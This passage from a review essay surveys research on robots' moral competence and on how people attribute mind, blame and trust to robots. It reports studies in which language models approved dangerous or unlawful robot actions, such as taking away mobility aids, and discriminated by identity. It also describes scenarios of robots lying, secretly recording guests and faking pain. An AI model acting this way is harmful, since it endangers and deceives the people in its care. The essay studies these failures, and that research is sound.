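Following a norm most of the time can still be unacceptable if the exceptions fall on the same people. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would make a robot treat people differently because of who they are. They borrowed the method of SayCan, an earlier robot system. The robot has a list of possible actions, each with a short text label l. Given an instruction i, the language model calculates how probable each label is as the next piece of text, and the robot picks the most probable:

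chosen action = the label l with the highest p(l | i)

Azeem and colleagues wrote sixteen prompts in which a model completes a sentence about what a robot will do. One prompt explains that the robot can stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and ends with "When interacting with a German person, I will stand at a distance that is". They then replaced "German" with dozens of other descriptions, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Some prompts concerned how the robot would treat one person, such as how urgently to rescue them, and others made it choose between two people, such as which hotel guest to help with luggage. Because a model might favour whoever comes first in the sentence, they ran the two-person prompts in both orders and averaged the results.

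Changing only the description of the person in the prompt changed the models' answers. For instance, the models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

A typical robot would have much more information about a person than a prompt that contains one fact. Helen's robot has seen her every evening for months. The word "elderly" in her file may hardly affect what it does because it has so much other information, or may affect it a great deal because it reads the word every time. A one-fact prompt can't show which is true. It can also force a model to give an answer that a well-behaved robot would decline to give. One prompt has a security robot rate people as a low, medium or high risk from a description such as their religion, with no option to say "I can't tell from that". Azeem and colleagues consider that task wrong in itself.

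Robots' vision software can also be biased. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the software that robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. They also describe an earlier study by Hundt and others, in which a robot program that matched pictures to words recognised Black people as "human" less often than people of other races, and picked women as "doctors" less often than men. A test that supplies every description in words does not check for these biases. A care-home robot with an unbiased language model might still be worse at noticing some residents lying on the floor.

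In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues gave the models free-form instructions, some of them dangerous or criminal. Every model they tested failed. For example, models approved taking away people's mobility aids, which would leave a wheelchair user stranded. A robot might not carry out a task that its language model has approved, because it may be unable to or another program may stop it. But the approval still removes one of the protections, and the people relying on the model may not know that.

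The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since done a lot of work on refusals. The failure rates are therefore out of date, but the method is still useful because anyone can run the same prompts on a new model.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests a similar kind of safety on a larger scale. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They generated undesirable situations from images of real places and from hospital reports of injuries, then compared AI models' judgements with people's about what a robot should do. They also gave models a "constitution", a written set of rules for the robot's conduct. The highest agreement with people's judgements using a constitution was 84.3 percent. Google later released an expanded version of the benchmark, which includes video, alongside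 Gemini Robotics 1.5.

Agreement of 84.3 percent means disagreement in about one case in six. How alarming that is for a robot that hands people medicine depends on which cases those are. A model that overestimates the danger of wet floors and one that rates mixing bleach with ammonia as safe could get the same score. The injury reports are a good source of questions because they describe things that hurt people, including accidents a programmer might never imagine. But a question about an injury already describes the hazard, whereas Helen's robot would have to notice by itself that the rug had slipped.

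### Whom to help first

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models choose differently for different countries, as people do, when a robot must decide whom to help. For example, two residents might call out at the same moment when the robot can go to only one of them. The study used four fairly old models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

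Ng and Kasneci wrote nine dilemmas for robots in care, education and public services. In each, the robot must choose between many people and few, a younger person and an older one, or someone of higher status and someone of lower status. For example, a robot in a hotel fire can lead out either three wheelchair users or one, and a rehabilitation robot can treat either a chief executive or a homeless patient. Both sides face roughly the same harm. Ng and Kasneci presented the dilemmas in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, and tried four styles of prompt. They ran each combination 100 times, which produced 14,400 decisions per model and 57,600 across the four models.

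For comparison they needed to know what people in each country prefer. They took this from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its data show how much each attribute, such as being young, affects the chance of being spared in a given country. Ng and Kasneci used a version that rescales this effect:

score = (country's effect − smallest effect of any country) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

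The United States scores 0.68 on sparing the larger group, and Japan scores 0.00. People in Japan also prefer to save more people, but their preference is the weakest in the ranking. A model that matched these differences would therefore choose the larger group somewhat less often in Japanese than in English.

The models mostly failed to do this. They did nearly twice as well on Ng and Kasneci's measure of calibration in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese, but even the better result relied heavily on rigid defaults. In dilemmas of many against few, models often chose the larger group almost every time in every language, which removed any difference between countries. Prompts that showed the model contrasting examples from different cultures gave the most consistent improvement, while prompts that only told it to reason sometimes made the results worse.

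One weakness of the comparison is that people who judged a fatal car crash might judge a tutoring session differently. Ng and Kasneci accept this and assume only that the countries would keep the same order. They mainly check whether a model ranks the countries in the same order as the human data. Four countries make only six pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order changes the result a lot. Each country also comes with its own language, so the design can't show whether a model would treat a Japanese care home differently if the prompt were in English.

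These audits leave open whether a robot should copy national preferences at all. In every country in the ranking, people on balance preferred to spare those of higher status. A robot that matched these preferences would tend to treat a chief executive before a homeless patient. Ng and Kasneci say they are describing preferences, not recommending them, and want audits like theirs to be used alongside protections for people's rights. Azeem and colleagues would count a robot that ranked patients by status or age as discriminating. A model that ignored status everywhere would therefore fail the first audit's test of whether it tracks culture but pass the second's test of fairness, and further testing could not settle which result matters more.

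The forced choice leaves out much of what a good carer would do. The models had to answer A or B, whereas a nurse with two distressed residents would call a colleague, speak to one while walking to the other, or quickly check who was worse off. The answers show which attributes affect a model's choice when everything else is equal, which is almost never the case in a care home.

### A roadmap for testing moral competence

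All these tests score a model's choices. In 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models choose for relevant reasons. They argue that this ability would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Nobody can test every situation in advance, so a manager would like to know that the robot got the tested ones right for reasons that also apply to the rest. The roadmap lists three obstacles to this kind of testing.

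The first is the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning. Language models are trained on well-known moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may be little more than recall. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that can't have appeared in the training data, designed to expose imitation. One of their examples, which UAB Reporter mentions, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

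They also want testers to ask the same question in several formats. In one case they cite, models gave substantially different answers, sometimes opposite ones, when asked for a brief reply in their own words instead of a multiple-choice answer. This casts some doubt on the audits by Azeem and Ng and their colleagues, whose models had to pick from a list. A robot talking to Helen produces its own words, so it might decide differently than it would in such an audit.

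The roadmap's second problem is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations, moral and otherwise, bear on a decision, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest that testers write each scenario with parts they can swap, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant part changes and keep it otherwise. Libert and colleagues reversed models' choices by rewording the scenario, which should have left the answers unchanged.

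When a test produces thousands of answers, researchers often use another language model to mark them. If that model misses the same moral features as the one it is marking, it will give full marks to answers that overlook them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a bootstrapping problem and avoids it by testing only for stability. Its method generates short stories across different moral concerns and social settings, makes changes that shouldn't matter morally, and checks whether the model still identifies the same moral features, so no marker has to know the right answer. But a robot that never noticed Helen's dizziness would also be perfectly stable, so this kind of test can show that a model is incompetent but not that it is competent.

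In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 papers that evaluated AI models between 2020 and 2025, and argue that evaluations have focused mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared cases. Kilov and colleagues object that such cases highlight the morally important features in advance. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the usual kind of case, but several did significantly worse on new cases that hid the important features among irrelevant details.

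This is one of the few results with a human baseline, and it is consistent with NormAct. In both, models often failed to notice moral considerations that they could handle once somebody pointed them out. However, the 2025 models are now old, and the newer planners in NormAct had to find the norm in a picture rather than a long story, which is a different task. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) criticizes researchers for concentrating on which values models hold and neglecting whether models can work out what those values require in practice. Helen's robot may rank respect for patients first and still fail to recognize that it should tell her before it reports her.

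The third problem is pluralism, since moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve it, and suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. People within one culture disagree too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas, and found that models agreed with people when people mostly agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models didn't reflect the division, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting them to consider more values reduced this gap substantially.

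A chatbot can deal with disagreement by setting out both sides, but a robot has to either report Helen's refusal or keep quiet. If 60 of 100 nurses would report it and 40 wouldn't, a robot that reported such refusals 60 percent of the time would match the nurses' split but treat Helen differently from one night to the next for no reason. The robot would do better to recognise that the case is contested and ask the nurse on duty. Few of these tests would credit that, though Kilov and colleagues do score whether a model notices that it needs more information.

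The roadmap's idea of competence also depends on agreement about which considerations are relevant. People can easily agree that the day of the week is irrelevant, but agreeing whether a person's age matters in an emergency is much harder. Some consider age an obvious reason to help a child first, and others consider that discrimination. Testers would have to settle such questions before marking answers, or restrict the test to considerations that nobody disputes.

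### The number of trials a robot would need

The roadmap concerns language models, and applying it to a robot with a body could take a long time. Suppose a tester varies ten details of Helen's refusal, including some that should matter, such as whether she fainted yesterday, and some that shouldn't, such as the colour of the tablet. With two possibilities for each detail, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. At 100 runs each, as in the experiment by Libert and colleagues, the robot would have to face 102,400 refusals. If each took five minutes, with an actor playing Helen, the trials would last nearly a year without a break. Much of the appeal of simulations and written prompts is that testers can run thousands of cases at once.

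Testing for rare failures also takes many trials. If a robot fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the tester to be 95 percent confident that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 times, this chance has to be below 5 percent at p = 0.001, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, these trials take 250 hours, and they cover only the kind of refusal that the actor performed. If the developer then updates the language model, the tester has to start again, because the old trials no longer establish how the robot will behave.

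## Experiments and surveys on the abilities people attribute to robots

Psychologists have mostly asked people whether robots can think or feel, deserve blame, or should be allowed to make decisions, rather than how often they expect a robot to succeed. The answers show which abilities people attribute to robots, but not whether people overestimate what robots can do. For example, a nurse who says that Helen's robot has feelings may know exactly how many falls it misses. A manager who calls it an appliance may still overestimate it by expecting it to detect every fall.

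### Thinking and feeling

Much of this research distinguishes between agency and experience. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), describe agency as the capacity to think, plan and carry out one's intentions, and experience as the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. The distinction comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. In their online survey, more than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters and judged which had more of some mental capacity. The thirteen characters included a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet. The answers varied mainly along these two dimensions. Adult humans scored near the top on both, while the robot got about half the maximum score for agency and almost nothing for experience.

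Most people seem to agree with Véliz that robots feel nothing. But the manager's mistake about the night shift concerns agency. She thinks the robot will notice a fall, work out that it matters and fetch someone, and she could think this even if she were sure the robot felt nothing. A middling agency score can't show whether she is wrong, because it only places the robot somewhere between a baby and an adult and isn't about any particular task.

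Language models may have made people less sure whether machines can have experiences. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, with no robot involved. About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some conscious experience, though most of them may still have thought it very unlikely.

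### Three videos about language models

Researchers can more easily test whether a description changes what people attribute to a machine, because they can choose the description. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with language models, again without a robot, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 adults in the United States with no special knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and the same account of how models learn from data. One video explained how models produce text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as social companions with intentions of their own.

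All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups based on how people's ratings correlated.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
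| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video slightly raised people's ratings. Those who watched it gave an average of 2.76 across all 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 for the other participants, a gap of 6 percent of the scale's range. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. Viewers therefore drew conclusions beyond what the video had told them, which is the step from cue to inference in the account of how overestimation causes harm.

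People who had watched the video about tools trusted the models' output most (4.77), reliably more than those who had watched the companion video (4.31). Unexpectedly, attributing more of a mind to the models didn't go with relying more on their output. Describing a care robot in a brochure as a dependable tool could therefore make a manager more overconfident than describing it as a friend, although the participants in this experiment weren't choosing a robot.

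In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, reading a reply from a fictitious model called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned diving there.

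People gave the same answer as Theta 75 percent of the time, although Theta was right only half the time. They agreed with it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong and 71 percent when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. The videos made almost no difference to overall agreement, which was between 74 and 77 percent in every group. But those who watched the video about mechanism were better at rejecting replies that contradicted themselves, agreeing with 57 percent of them, compared with 62 percent for all participants.

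This comes closer to measuring overestimation than most of the research, because the experimenters knew how often Theta was right. But people can agree with Theta without expecting it to be right. A person who ignored Theta and guessed would still agree with it half the time. Agreement would be higher on questions where many people already believed the wrong answer, which Chen and colleagues suspect was true of some. A control group that answered without seeing Theta's replies would have shown how much of the 75 percent was due to Theta.

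People also attributed less ability to the models after using them. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who rated the models after answering the questions gave lower scores for cognitive capacities (5.41) than people who rated them before (5.83). The difference was slightly larger among those who had watched the video about tools. This suggests that experience can correct an inflated impression, at least when the model contradicts itself in half its replies. A care home manager would get this correction much more slowly, because a robot that fails to detect a fall at night looks the same as a robot on a night when nobody fell.

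In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people to rate a model's mental capacities and then decide whether to change their answers on its advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who thought it more conscious did not. If the same is true of robots, critics concerned about reliance should worry more about cues that make a robot seem intelligent than about cues that make it seem to care.

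### Robovie in the closet

People who read a written description of a robot don't meet the robot itself. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues studied how children respond to one in person, using Robovie, a humanoid robot about as tall as a child. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 talked and played with Robovie for about a quarter of an hour. An experimenter then interrupted a game and ordered the robot into a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair and that it was afraid of being in there alone, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

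In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. Most also thought it could be a friend and that people should treat it fairly. But most didn't think it had a right to its freedom or should be able to vote. Kahn and colleagues suggested that children may be forming a new category for such robots, somewhere between living things and objects.

*Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012) reports an experiment in which 40 undergraduates each took part in a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding enough items. The robot, Robovie, kept score and wrongly told them that they had found too few. When they objected, it insisted that it was right. About 65 percent of them said that Robovie was morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable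 than a vending machine that had kept their money.

The two Robovie studies are among the best studies of attribution, because participants had just spent time with a real robot and the adults had lost something through its mistake. However, they can't show that people overestimate robots, because a hidden operator controlled Robovie in both. A child who called Robovie intelligent was roughly right about the behavior she had seen, because it depended on human intelligence. If she was mistaken, it was about where that intelligence came from. That mistake would matter if she later met a Robovie with no operator and expected it to behave the same way.

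The adults' blame is also weak evidence of what they had expected. They assigned it after the robot had failed, when they presumably thought less of its counting than before.

### Blame for robots in moral dilemmas

Researchers have studied blame much more often with short stories. In their framework for moral competence, Malle and Scheutz had already noted that people readily blame robots that break norms, both in stories and in person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared blame for robots and people in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and they blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. By contrast, they blamed the human more for making the sacrifice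 than for doing nothing, even though most of them thought the sacrifice permissible.

The robot in those stories had no particular appearance, so nobody knew what participants had imagined. For *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz worked with designers to add drawings. In their first experiment, 633 people read about a coal mine where four miners are trapped in a runaway train. Depending on the version, a repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and can't hear it. Participants rated how much blame the agent deserved on a slider from "None at all" to "The most blame possible".

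As in the earlier experiments, people in the three studies judged the mechanical-looking robot by a different standard from the human, but they did not do this with the humanoid. The text described both robots the same way, so the difference came from the drawing. This is fairly good evidence that a robot's face and body affect which norms people apply to it. A family might therefore react differently to two different-looking care robots that left Helen on the floor for the same reason.

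The pattern also depends on wording. Malle and Scheutz mention that it can disappear when the story emphasises the victims, for instance by saying that the agent directs the train "toward the single miner". The pattern does hold outside the United States. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports parallel judgements of blame from American and Japanese participants, even though people often assume that the Japanese have a special relationship with robots.

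Such results are consistent with people wanting robots to save as many lives as possible. More broadly, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) concludes from more than 80 randomised experiments that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. But the trolley stories always set saving more people against doing nothing. The eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, used a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. A robot could save one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants thought better of the robot when it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. So people want robots to consider more than the number of lives saved. They may also want robots to judge who is at fault, which takes much more moral competence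 than counting lives.

None of these experiments measures whether people overestimate robots, because the stories specify what the robot can do. In the mine story, the robot notices the train, determines who will die and then decides what to do. A participant who accepts this as part of the story isn't being credulous about robots. The answers show which norms people would apply to a robot with these abilities, but not whether people think the robots on sale have them.

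### Blame after a robot's mistake

Critics such as Johnson and Miller worry that treating robots as agents will let the people behind them escape blame. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper about robot errors, reviews several relevant experiments by others. In one, participants blamed a robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors when the researchers described it as non-autonomous. When the researchers described it as autonomous, participants blamed it almost as much as they blamed the human who worked with it. In another study, however, people assigned more responsibility to partners, human or machine, that they thought had less agency.

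If the first result is right, the word "autonomous" in a brochure could affect an inquiry into Helen's fall. But participants who rate each party separately can blame both heavily, so the comparison between robot and co-worker doesn't show that the co-worker was blamed less.

People's reasons for blaming humans and machines also differ. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked about a decision whether to launch a lethal military strike. They think blame differs because people less readily see artificial agents as part of the social structures that can justify a person's actions. A nurse who left Helen's room because the home's rules required it could cite the rules in her defence. People might not accept the same defence from a robot, even though the robot is far less able to disobey.

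Stedtler and Leventi are mainly concerned with who is unfairly blamed. They cite a study in which male participants liked male robots but not female ones when the robots refused morally questionable commands. Many assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people who get used to blaming such machines for not complying enough will treat women the same way. They point to some evidence that people's behaviour towards robots carries over to how they treat other people, but present their own claim as a reason for more research.

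### Who should make moral decisions

In nine studies of driving, parole, medicine and war, Bigman and Gray found that people were reluctant to let robots make moral decisions. One might expect the opposite if people generally overestimated robots' moral ability. In the first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new model of car. They then rated their agreement that this was appropriate on a scale from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than one of the program about seven times in eight.

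The gap may be so large partly because people are used to human drivers, and because one of Uber's autonomous cars had already killed a pedestrian when the paper appeared. But the aversion also appeared in stories about doctors and soldiers, and it persisted when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well. People therefore weren't objecting only because they expected worse results, which matters for the danger claim. Someone can think a robot would choose correctly and still think it shouldn't be the one to choose, much as Sparrow does.

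Whether people would let a machine make a decision and how well they expect it to decide should therefore be measured separately. Bigman and Gray's ratings are consistent with participants overestimating the machines, underestimating them or judging them accurately. Bigman and Gray also tried to make the machines more acceptable. Participants were more willing to accept a machine that only gave advice. Making it seem more able to feel didn't help, and making it seem more expert helped only when the text made its advantage over the human very obvious. Someone selling robots to a reluctant care home therefore has a reason to exaggerate their accuracy.

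Older opinion polls show similar reluctance among the general public. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), 60 percent of respondents across the European Union wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people, and 34 percent wanted to ban them from education. In the Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), 59 percent of American adults said they wouldn't want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. Their most common reason was the loss of human contact. These polls are much better than online experiments for estimating how common an attitude is, since their samples represent a whole population. But both predate language-model robots, and both measured what people want rather than how well they think a robot would do the job. Someone may reject a robot caregiver for fear of loneliness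 without doubting that it can detect a fall.

People judge moral advice very differently when they don't know where it came from. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one written by a person and the other by the language model GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, participants could usually tell which one, perhaps partly because it was better written.

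In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Both experiments tested only text, and the readers may have judged the text correctly. They would overestimate the model if they concluded that it could also handle the situation in Helen's corridor, but neither experiment tested whether they did. The tests of robots suggest that this would be a serious mistake, because planners often broke norms that they could follow once somebody pointed them out.

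The blind ratings and the aversion are compatible. *A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which people tended to rate moral judgements lower when they believed that an AI wrote them. Helen's family would know that the advice came from a robot, so they might discount it more than readers discounted an anonymous paragraph, or the robot's voice and manner might offset this effect. To find out, researchers would have to give the same advice through a robot, a screen and a nurse.

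### Robots that lie, record or act hurt

Sharkey and Sharkey think that robots deceive people when they seem to have feelings, and Danaher mostly disagrees. Rosero and colleagues, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), asked 498 people online what they thought. Each read one of three stories, written to match the three forms of deception that Danaher distinguishes. In one, a robot caring for a woman lies to her about her dead husband to spare her distress. In another, a housekeeping robot in a rented holiday home secretly records the guests. In the last, a robot says it is in pain while moving a heavy object with a co-worker in a shop.

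| Story | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Said somebody else was deceptive too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about the husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | about 21% |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | about 80% |
| Pretended pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | about 25% |

People found the lie and the pretended pain about equally deceptive but approved only of the lie. Most saw a purpose in the lie, writing that it protected Maria from harm or spared her feelings. Far fewer could justify the pretended pain, and nearly all who did said that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. These results count against the view that ordinary users don't mind a robot's show of emotion, and against the view that honesty is all people want from a care robot.

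The right-hand column is relevant to the worry about displaced responsibility. When the robot recorded guests, 111 people named the property's owner or manager as deceptive, and 16 named the robot's maker or programmer. Describing the robot as the one that deceived did not stop them from seeing who benefited. In the other two stories, most people named only the robot. The people behind a robot may therefore be more likely to escape blame when it is less obvious how they benefit from its behavior, as when a manufacturer makes a robot wince.

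Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, so the results could depend on details such as Maria's age or the fact that guests were paying to stay. When asked what they had been judging, between 28 and 40 percent of the participants in each group didn't name the behaviour that the researchers had in mind. Because participants read that the robot was pretending, the study measured whether people condemn such conduct once they know about it, not how many would have believed that the robot was hurt.

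*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of what people in two retirement villages in England believed about a robot that showed emotion. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 completed the study. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which the robot, Pepper, told them about the Seven Wonders of the World. For ten of them, Pepper behaved neutrally in four sessions and showed emotion in the other four. The remaining four people saw only the neutral robot. To show happiness, Pepper raised its chin, spoke faster and at a higher pitch, and made larger gestures. An experimenter out of sight told Pepper when to continue, because its speech recognition was unreliable.

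Van Maris and colleagues reasoned that if the emotional robot seemed more intelligent, or more of a social being, it might have deceived people. The ten participants' ratings of the robot after the emotional sessions did not differ significantly from their ratings after the neutral ones on any of the 13 scales. The ten did see the robot as more of a social presence than the four who met only the neutral version. But with 13 scales, the probability of at least one significant difference arising by chance is about 49% (1 − 0.95¹³, if the scales are independent). And with ten people, the study could have missed anything short of a large effect.

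The interviews are more informative than the scales. Three people thought Pepper had deceived them, and all three found this acceptable because they wouldn't have enjoyed talking to a robot that seemed too much like a machine. Two of them were the only participants who became highly attached to it. Most of the other participants said Pepper couldn't deceive them because it was a machine. Everyone in the analysis was cognitively healthy, so the study can't settle Sharkey and Sharkey's concern about people with dementia. But it does show that someone can know a robot's feelings are an act, approve of the act and still grow fond of the robot.

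It is unknown whether these people overestimated Pepper. They reported in a questionnaire how intelligent the robot seemed, but nobody asked them what they thought it would do if one of them fell.

### What a questionnaire answer means

Suppose a nurse ticks "agree" next to "The robot understands the residents" on a survey. She may believe it, or she may mean only that the robot usually gives a suitable reply, just as people say that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold. She may also have no view and tick something because the form requires an answer. Researchers can't tell from her answer which is true, and this matters for safety because only a nurse who believes the robot understands the residents has a reason to leave a resident alone with it.

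The problem is worst when a question presupposes what it is meant to test. For example, "How much blame does the robot deserve?" presupposes that robots can deserve blame. Participants may answer zero because they think robots can't deserve blame, or because they think robots are moral agents and this one did nothing wrong.

Asking people to explain their answers helps a good deal. Malle and Scheutz did this after each moral judgement, and report that about 30 percent of the participants in their earlier studies had dismissed the idea of artificial moral agents outright. The others mostly gave the same kinds of reasons for robots as for people, such as how many people would die and whether the agent had a choice. In the story about pretended pain, 28 percent of Rosero and colleagues' participants mentioned the robot's programming or said that a robot can't deceive. An average score doesn't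 show how many people respond in these ways. But people can also make up reasons for an answer they gave without thinking.

Researchers can also include questions whose answers shouldn't change. If Chen and colleagues' companion video had simply made people more inclined to say yes, it should also have raised the ratings for hunger and tiredness. It didn't, which is some evidence against mere compliance, though the evidence would be stronger if those ratings hadn't been so close to the bottom of the scale, where even a compliant person may be reluctant to agree. Kahn's comparison with a vending machine works in a similar way. People often get angry at vending machines without considering them responsible, so blame for a robot means more if it exceeds the blame they give a vending machine.

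Behaviour, like survey answers, can mislead researchers about the abilities people attribute to robots. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, cites earlier research showing that people apply social rules to computers even when they know that the computers are artificial. In the 1960s, users attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program. A person who thanks a robot may therefore be polite out of habit, so the thanks do not prove a belief about the robot's abilities. Behaviour is better evidence when it requires people to give something up, such as a second opinion, in order to follow the robot.

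None of these methods measures how often people expect a robot to succeed, and most weren't designed to. To measure this, a researcher would have to name a task and ask the manager for a number: "Of the next 20 residents who fall at night, how many will the robot report within five minutes?" She can answer without deciding whether the robot understands anything, so it matters much less whether she uses words like "understand" literally. Paying her for accuracy would discourage careless or polite answers. The researcher could then compare her answer with the number of falls the robot reported in time. If she said 19 and the robot reported 14, she overestimated its success rate by 25 percentage points.

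Getting the count would take the most effort, because a single home might take months to have 20 falls at night. Even then, 14 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 85 percent. Actors could stage more falls, but they usually fall where the camera can see them, so the robot would probably do better with them than with Helen.

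## Experiments on following and relying on robots

To find out whether people will follow a robot's instructions, researchers give them a chance to obey one and count how many do. People's predictions about a robot don't show this. A manager's estimate of how many falls a robot will report, for example, doesn't show whether she would walk away from a fire exit if the robot told her to. The count alone doesn't measure overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, because people can sensibly follow a robot that is usually right, or follow one they distrust, for instance to be polite.

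### The evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech

In the best-known of these experiments, Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, didn't know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. While the volunteers completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

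Each volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants. Half of them had seen the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice on the way to the conference room. All 26 followed it in the emergency. To see how much 26 people can establish, suppose that a proportion p of all similar people would follow. The chance that 26 in a row do so is p²⁶, and the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5 percent:

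p²⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.87

The interval is therefore 87 to 100 percent. For the 13 people who had seen the robot get lost, the group most relevant to overtrust, the same calculation gives 75 to 100 percent. Chance is a poor explanation of the result, but the calculation can't show whether older people in a care home would behave like students.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it were all among the 16 people in later trials, which tested worse failures.

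| Failure in the later trials | Followed | Waited with the robot | Used the marked exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter said so | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot broke down and later gave directions from where it had stopped | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot broke down, then pointed to a dark room that furniture blocked | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Telling people that the robot was broken hardly changed their behaviour, but an obviously bad instruction during the emergency did. The groups were very small, though, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who followed the robot towards the dark room is about 4 to 78 percent.

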